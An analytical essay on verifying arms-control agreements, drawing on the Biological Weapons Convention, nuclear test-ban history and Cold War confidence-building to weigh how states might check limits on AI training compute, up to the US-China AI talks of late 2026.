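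Inspectors in the 1970s would probably have struggled to prove a violation. Large parts of Biopreparat looked like a drug industry, and the visitors of 1991 knew where to go and what to ask because Pasechnik had told them. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far stronger powers than any treaty would have given them, and they still took four years to uncover its offensive programme. Iraq told them that its main anthrax factory, Al Hakam, made animal feed. It admitted to the programme only in July 1995, after the inspectors had found, partly from suppliers' records, that it had imported many tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria and could not credibly explain what they were for.

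Some Soviet sites would have been harder to explain away, such as Stepnogorsk, which had enormous fermenters and underground bunkers for filling munitions. Even without proving a violation, routine inspections might have forced the programme to become smaller and more scattered, which would have been worthwhile.

The convention also did some good without inspectors. Richard Guthrie, who reports on its meetings, credits it in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as people had feared. No government now openly claims a right to have them. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme even from most of its own officials, and once defectors exposed it, Yeltsin renounced it instead of defending it. Lewis offers a competing explanation, that the weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect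 the attacker. Both explanations are probably right, and nobody has a good way to separate their effects. But the drawbacks Lewis describes would have applied to the Soviet Union too, and they did not stop its programme.

### Why biology is harder to inspect than missile silos

*Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 kinds of military technology, explains the difference with two variables. "Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When the two look alike, the outsider needs a closer look. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When both use it widely, a close look will reveal many secrets unrelated to the treaty. A technology with low distinguishability and high integration falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections but are unwilling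 to allow them.

Long-range rockets show how much the first variable can matter. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space and missile programmes. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos at isolated bases, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now distinguish the two in satellite images, so negotiators dropped the demand for inspections and reached an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change would have helped even if the satellites had not improved.

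Biology became harder to control over the same period. The organisms are microscopic, weapons work uses much of the same equipment as medical research, and a plant can switch quickly between the two. Evidence gathered from outside a plant can also mislead. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after soil samples and satellite pictures seemed to link it to banned weapons. Lewis cites the attack as a warning. Zakaria and Naik add that inspecting only the highest-security laboratories would not be enough, because a weapon could come from a less secure laboratory or a network of small ones.

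Vaynman and Volpe's own ratings raise a problem for the theory, however:

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Easy | Low | Low | Treaties with varied verification |
| Nuclear, from 1945 | Hard | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Hard | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
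| Biological weapons, from 1953 | Hard | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |

Chemical and biological weapons get identical ratings on the two variables, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors and lets members request challenge inspections, so something else must explain the difference. One explanation may be timing, since the chemical treaty came after Moscow had accepted inspectors for missiles. Another may be quantity, since a chemical arsenal usually takes tonnes of material that inspectors can try to trace, while a few bacteria can multiply into a dangerous amount within days. The two variables are therefore better at identifying what makes inspection difficult than at predicting whether governments will agree to it.

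Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to fall into the dead zone. They do not rate data centres, and they leave out microprocessors as mere components, but they say most of the technologies they excluded would do badly on both variables. By their criteria, AI data centres would too. A large data centre is easy to find, but it looks the same from outside whether its chips are training a model to design weapons or to answer customers' questions, and the operator can switch between the two by loading different software. Data centres may be worse than biology on integration. Germ weapons have only a narrow military role, whereas computing serves hospitals, banks and most parts of a modern armed force, so an inspector with free access could learn about all of them.

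This placement assumes that the treaty limits what AI is used for. A cap on training compute would be easier to check, because inspectors would need to know how much computation went into a model, but not its purpose. Baker's proposed chip accounts also have no real equivalent in biology, because bacteria, unlike chips, multiply. But a treaty that banned training models for hostile purposes would have much the same verification problem as the Biological Weapons Convention.

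Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could also escape the dead zone by restricting behaviour whose effects others can observe, rather than the technology itself. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

### Attempts to add verification

Since 1987, members have exchanged voluntary annual reports on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. These reports are still the main routine source of official information under the convention. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 members submitted one in the latest count, and 74 of them restricted access to theirs.

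A more serious effort began in 1991, when members asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept some visits to them, and it would have allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. Addressing the first objection would have made the second worse, because visits intrusive enough to catch more cheats would also have exposed more secrets. No other government could save the protocol, and the talks stopped.

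Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no part binds anyone until members accept the whole, so agreement is further off than that figure suggests. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States was questioning language about "legally-binding" verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if the last session failed.

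That session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even a successful session would not bring inspectors soon, because a draft from December 2025 would only have created another working group to develop verification measures.

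The United States seemed to change its position in September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that it would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov welcomed the idea. But Trump spent less than two minutes on it, and *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders in The Trench, found no published plan behind it. At an American lunchtime event in Geneva that December, officials talked about using AI to improve the annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI.

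A year later, there was little sign of the system. When the August 2026 session opened, the United States had submitted no working paper on it. The only paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the convention as largely untested.

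AI could still help by comparing members' reports with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flagging discrepancies for people to investigate. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that this approach would be biased against open countries. They publish the most data, so the software would flag more discrepancies for them than for countries that publish little. The software would have had some trouble with Biopreparat, because its weapons scientists mostly kept their important results out of journals. Investigators would also still need permission to visit a site that the software flagged as suspicious.

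### Whether unverified limits are worthless

Governments often sign arms-control agreements that have no verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all, not even a procedure for raising concerns. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

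These figures come from a two-day research event and are best read as a rough guide. The essay includes the SALT talks among its examples of independent inspection, although the 1972 agreements allowed no inspectors. More importantly, it counts what agreements provide for, not whether states obeyed them. States may also watch each other closely under an agreement that provides for no oversight. Vaynman and Volpe cite the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had no inspections but limited warships that intelligence services could observe in the shipyards.

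The most useful comparison with the biological ban is the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002, or Moscow Treaty, which was only a few hundred words long. It required the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I until 2009. The United States got below 2,200 that year. Both countries were under 2,200 in the first New START figures, from 2011, though those figures counted each bomber as one warhead.

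The 2002 Moscow Treaty succeeded largely because it required little beyond what the United States and Russia had already decided to do. President George W. Bush had announced the American cuts before there was a treaty, and Russia could not afford to keep its old arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention worked for the United States for the same reason, since President Nixon had already ordered the stockpile destroyed. It failed with the Soviet Union, whose leaders still wanted the weapons and thought they could hide them.

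An unverified limit can therefore be worth signing. It can record a decision that both sides have made, and it gives other states a standard to appeal to if a defector brings evidence of cheating. It gives much less protection against a government that sees a large advantage in cheating. A cap on training compute would probably face that problem, because Washington and Beijing both want more powerful AI and each would fear that the other was building it in secret.

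## Objections from secrecy, politics and the nature of AI

Inspections could ease that fear, but they would also give each government information it could use against the other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare, even though rivals could usually save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a war. For many weapons, no level of transparency meets both conditions.

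One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where the government complained that UN weapons inspectors were spying on it. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British air strikes on the country, American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the trade-off to AI in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computing, and to let the other side monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other was building. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something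 looked wrong.

To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. American analysts could use the same information to estimate how quickly China can assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its armed forces. Chinese analysts could learn how an American company organises its most valuable industrial process.

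### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Satellites and automated analysis let states check more from outside, which might ease the trade-off. Daley argues that such technology can also worsen it, because software that detects a forbidden training run can reveal other information from the same data.

If each data centre reported only its total chip use every week, a rival government might still learn within a year how often a company runs large experiments and how reliable its equipment is. By combining the totals with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific papers, the rival might even work out when the company's next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore report less. The rival would then be less sure that the government was complying and would ask for more access, which would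 increase that government's fear of spying.

This is plausible, but Daley gives no example of an agreement that failed for this reason alone. Missile inspections also became less intrusive between START I and New START. Some of the exposure would occur even without a treaty, since intelligence services can already study foreign data centres. A government deciding whether to sign should count only the additional exposure the treaty would cause.

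Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means separating the proof of compliance from everything else. The equipment would keep inspectors from seeing what they did not need, so the inspected country would not have to rely on their promise to ignore it. That country could also check what the inspectors had collected, stored and passed on. The soft covers that hosts put over warheads during New START inspections did something similar.

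*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines one way to do this in a data centre. Network taps would record evidence of what the chips were doing, and the system would commit to those records so that nobody could change them later. Computers with no outside connection would then check random samples. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually replace those computers.

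Nobody has shown that such a filter would work against a determined government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but a whole treaty would involve far more. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If inspectors can ask whether a site has more chips than a number they choose, they can halve the range of possible counts with each question, and ten questions would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. A treaty would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers. A filter in a data centre also can't stop a rival's spies from collecting the same information elsewhere.

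### How much doubt is acceptable

Even with a good filter, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of some suspicious tremors.

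Better seismology had helped bring the American demand for inspections down from about 20 a few years earlier, but it could not settle whether seven were needed or three were enough, because that depended on how much risk of cheating Washington would accept and how much risk of spying Moscow would accept. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections should work. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

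Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, describes how politicians used real technical doubts in the debate over a complete test ban. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 and reduced the seismic signal about seventyfold. But that explosion was tiny by nuclear standards, and a larger one would need a much larger cavity, dug in secret. Opponents of a ban could emphasise that the trick was possible, while supporters could reply that it was difficult and that the cheat might well be caught.

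A limit on training compute would start the same kind of argument. Negotiators would have to decide what size of hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Opponents of the treaty could keep proposing new ways to cheat and demand that inspectors rule out each one. Daley suggests that the two sides agree in advance which methods of cheating to test, let independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty but not instructions for cheating. This would make it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever agreement came close, though it would not remove the politics.

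Panda and McKeon also think politics, at home and abroad, has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology has. They warn people working on AI against planning only for the worst case. Governments have sometimes avoided this. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, gave senators considering the INF Treaty a practical standard: the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it.

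For AI, "early enough" may be the hardest part of that standard to meet. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished the model and copied it, they can report the violation but cannot undo it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed beforehand, such as closer inspection or losing access to the other country's market.

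### Critics of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Some critics of the comparison reject arms control for AI altogether, while others object only to particular nuclear models.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object mainly to the idea of an "IAEA for AI". They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel that works because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent material, because smugglers already get advanced chips into China, other countries may learn to make them, and anyone can copy a model or an algorithm.

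These are good reasons to doubt that a few countries could keep AI from everyone else. They are weaker objections to an agreement between the United States and China, because each could declare its own chips and let the other check them. If China built more chip factories, inspectors would have more places to monitor, but their work would not depend on a Western monopoly on chipmaking.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. That difference makes AI limits easier to verify. The IAEA has to worry about enough material for a single bomb, but if a training run slightly over the limit gives only a slight advantage, AI inspectors can miss some small violations and concentrate on the largest runs.

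Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization to nuclear-style controls. That organisation audits how well its members oversee aviation safety, which is a kind of verification. But it deals with governments that mostly want safe aircraft, and it does not need to search for undeclared airlines.

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg go much further in an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI as though it were a weapon. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that inspectors cannot check or limit computing time, model weights or engineering talent. (They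 disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

Their argument is strong against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI but much weaker against a cap on training compute. Their own policy depends on tracking chips, since they want to deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access, and to extend this to chips already sold. They admit that current controls leak, and mention three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Inspectors could use some of the same methods that officials would need to improve those controls, and export controls will not work well either if chips are impossible to track.

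Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to ignore a treaty that American courts would enforce against American companies. That is a good reason to reject a treaty that is unverified or relies on company records alone, but a weaker argument against inspections, which exist because governments do not trust each other. Dodge and Hochberg stress the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, but the Soviets did destroy their INF missiles while American inspectors watched.

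The example of Germany after the First World War is harder to answer, because it suggests that detecting a violation achieves little unless somebody is prepared to respond. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it. Similarly, the United States later detected Russia's 9M729 missile but could not make Russia give it up.

Panda also criticized the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche. But in the companion piece with McKeon, Panda calls verification one area where the analogy still offers useful guidance. Someone can therefore reject the broader comparison and still learn from how rivals checked each other's missiles.

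### If one country could stay ahead for good

Neither superpower gave up much by accepting a ceiling on nuclear missiles, an advantage that AI limits may lack. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and a few hundred extra missiles would not have changed that.

Daley concedes that if the first country to build a vastly superior AI could use it to stay ahead permanently, the leading country would have little reason to accept a limit, or even to warn its rival about a training run. The proposal to declare large runs assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting one. Horowitz and Kahn, who otherwise think AI's value accrues gradually, also allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead.

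The country that is behind might also refuse. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority with inspectors to control atomic energy. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which was working on its first bomb, rejected the plan.

However, rivals do not need equal arsenals to reach an agreement. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and still signed the partial test ban. Its lead did not make it safe, because the Soviet Union could already do it terrible damage. The United States and China might similarly share an interest in an agreement if both fear losing control of advanced AI, or if neither is confident of winning the race and keeping its lead.

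This objection is more serious than the others, because no inspection system will persuade a government to stop if it expects permanent dominance. Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as its real capabilities. In September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). He was also reluctant to add guardrails that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). A president who thinks this way could still agree to share warnings, but would probably resist a cap.

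### Testing the tools before a treaty

Panda and McKeon advise governments to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They also recommend assembling technical advisers and setting up an exchange between verification experts. Nuclear testing provides two precedents for this kind of work.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger from a distance.

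In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two governments let each other's scientists measure nuclear tests up close. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans put a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from the wave's speed. They could then compare this estimate with the seismic readings. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

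In a fairly simple AI version, each country could carry out a training run while the other tried to measure, with its own instruments, how much computing the run used. Neither would have to use its best model or its most sensitive data centre, and both would learn how much sensitive information their instruments revealed.

In 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. They ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of their ideas for its detection network. But the experts could not hurry the politicians, who did not begin negotiating the treaty until 1994.

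Daley warns that AI is changing too quickly for a 20-year project, and that the seismologists could rely on existing arms-control institutions. Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could start with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings. AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists would measure what each verification system detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. Even if no treaty followed, governments would know better which objections were real.

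### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than joint testing. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), Prescott complained that the two governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action".

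Lonergan points out that these arrangements are not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI. She argues for judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of escalation by accident or misunderstanding because they make rivals less secretive and help them communicate.

A duty to declare large AI training runs could develop into a right to inspect them, as happened with military exercises in Cold War Europe. In 1975, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in Helsinki to announce manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead, but nobody had a right to inspect them. In 1986, in Stockholm, the same countries lowered the threshold, lengthened the notice and gave one another the right to inspect. American officers inspected a Soviet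 exercise near Minsk the next year. But the European process took 11 years, and it advanced furthest after Gorbachev came to power and wanted better relations with the West.

An incident channel also depends on a government admitting that something has gone wrong. The Soviet Union lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, and a government that had lost control of an AI system might be just as reluctant to admit it. The transparency–security trade-off applies even to diplomatic talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials support the talks partly because the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this and will be careful about what they reveal.

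Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very hard to verify, because a missile launched on a person's decision looks the same from a distance as one launched by software.

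The competition continued alongside the talks. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.
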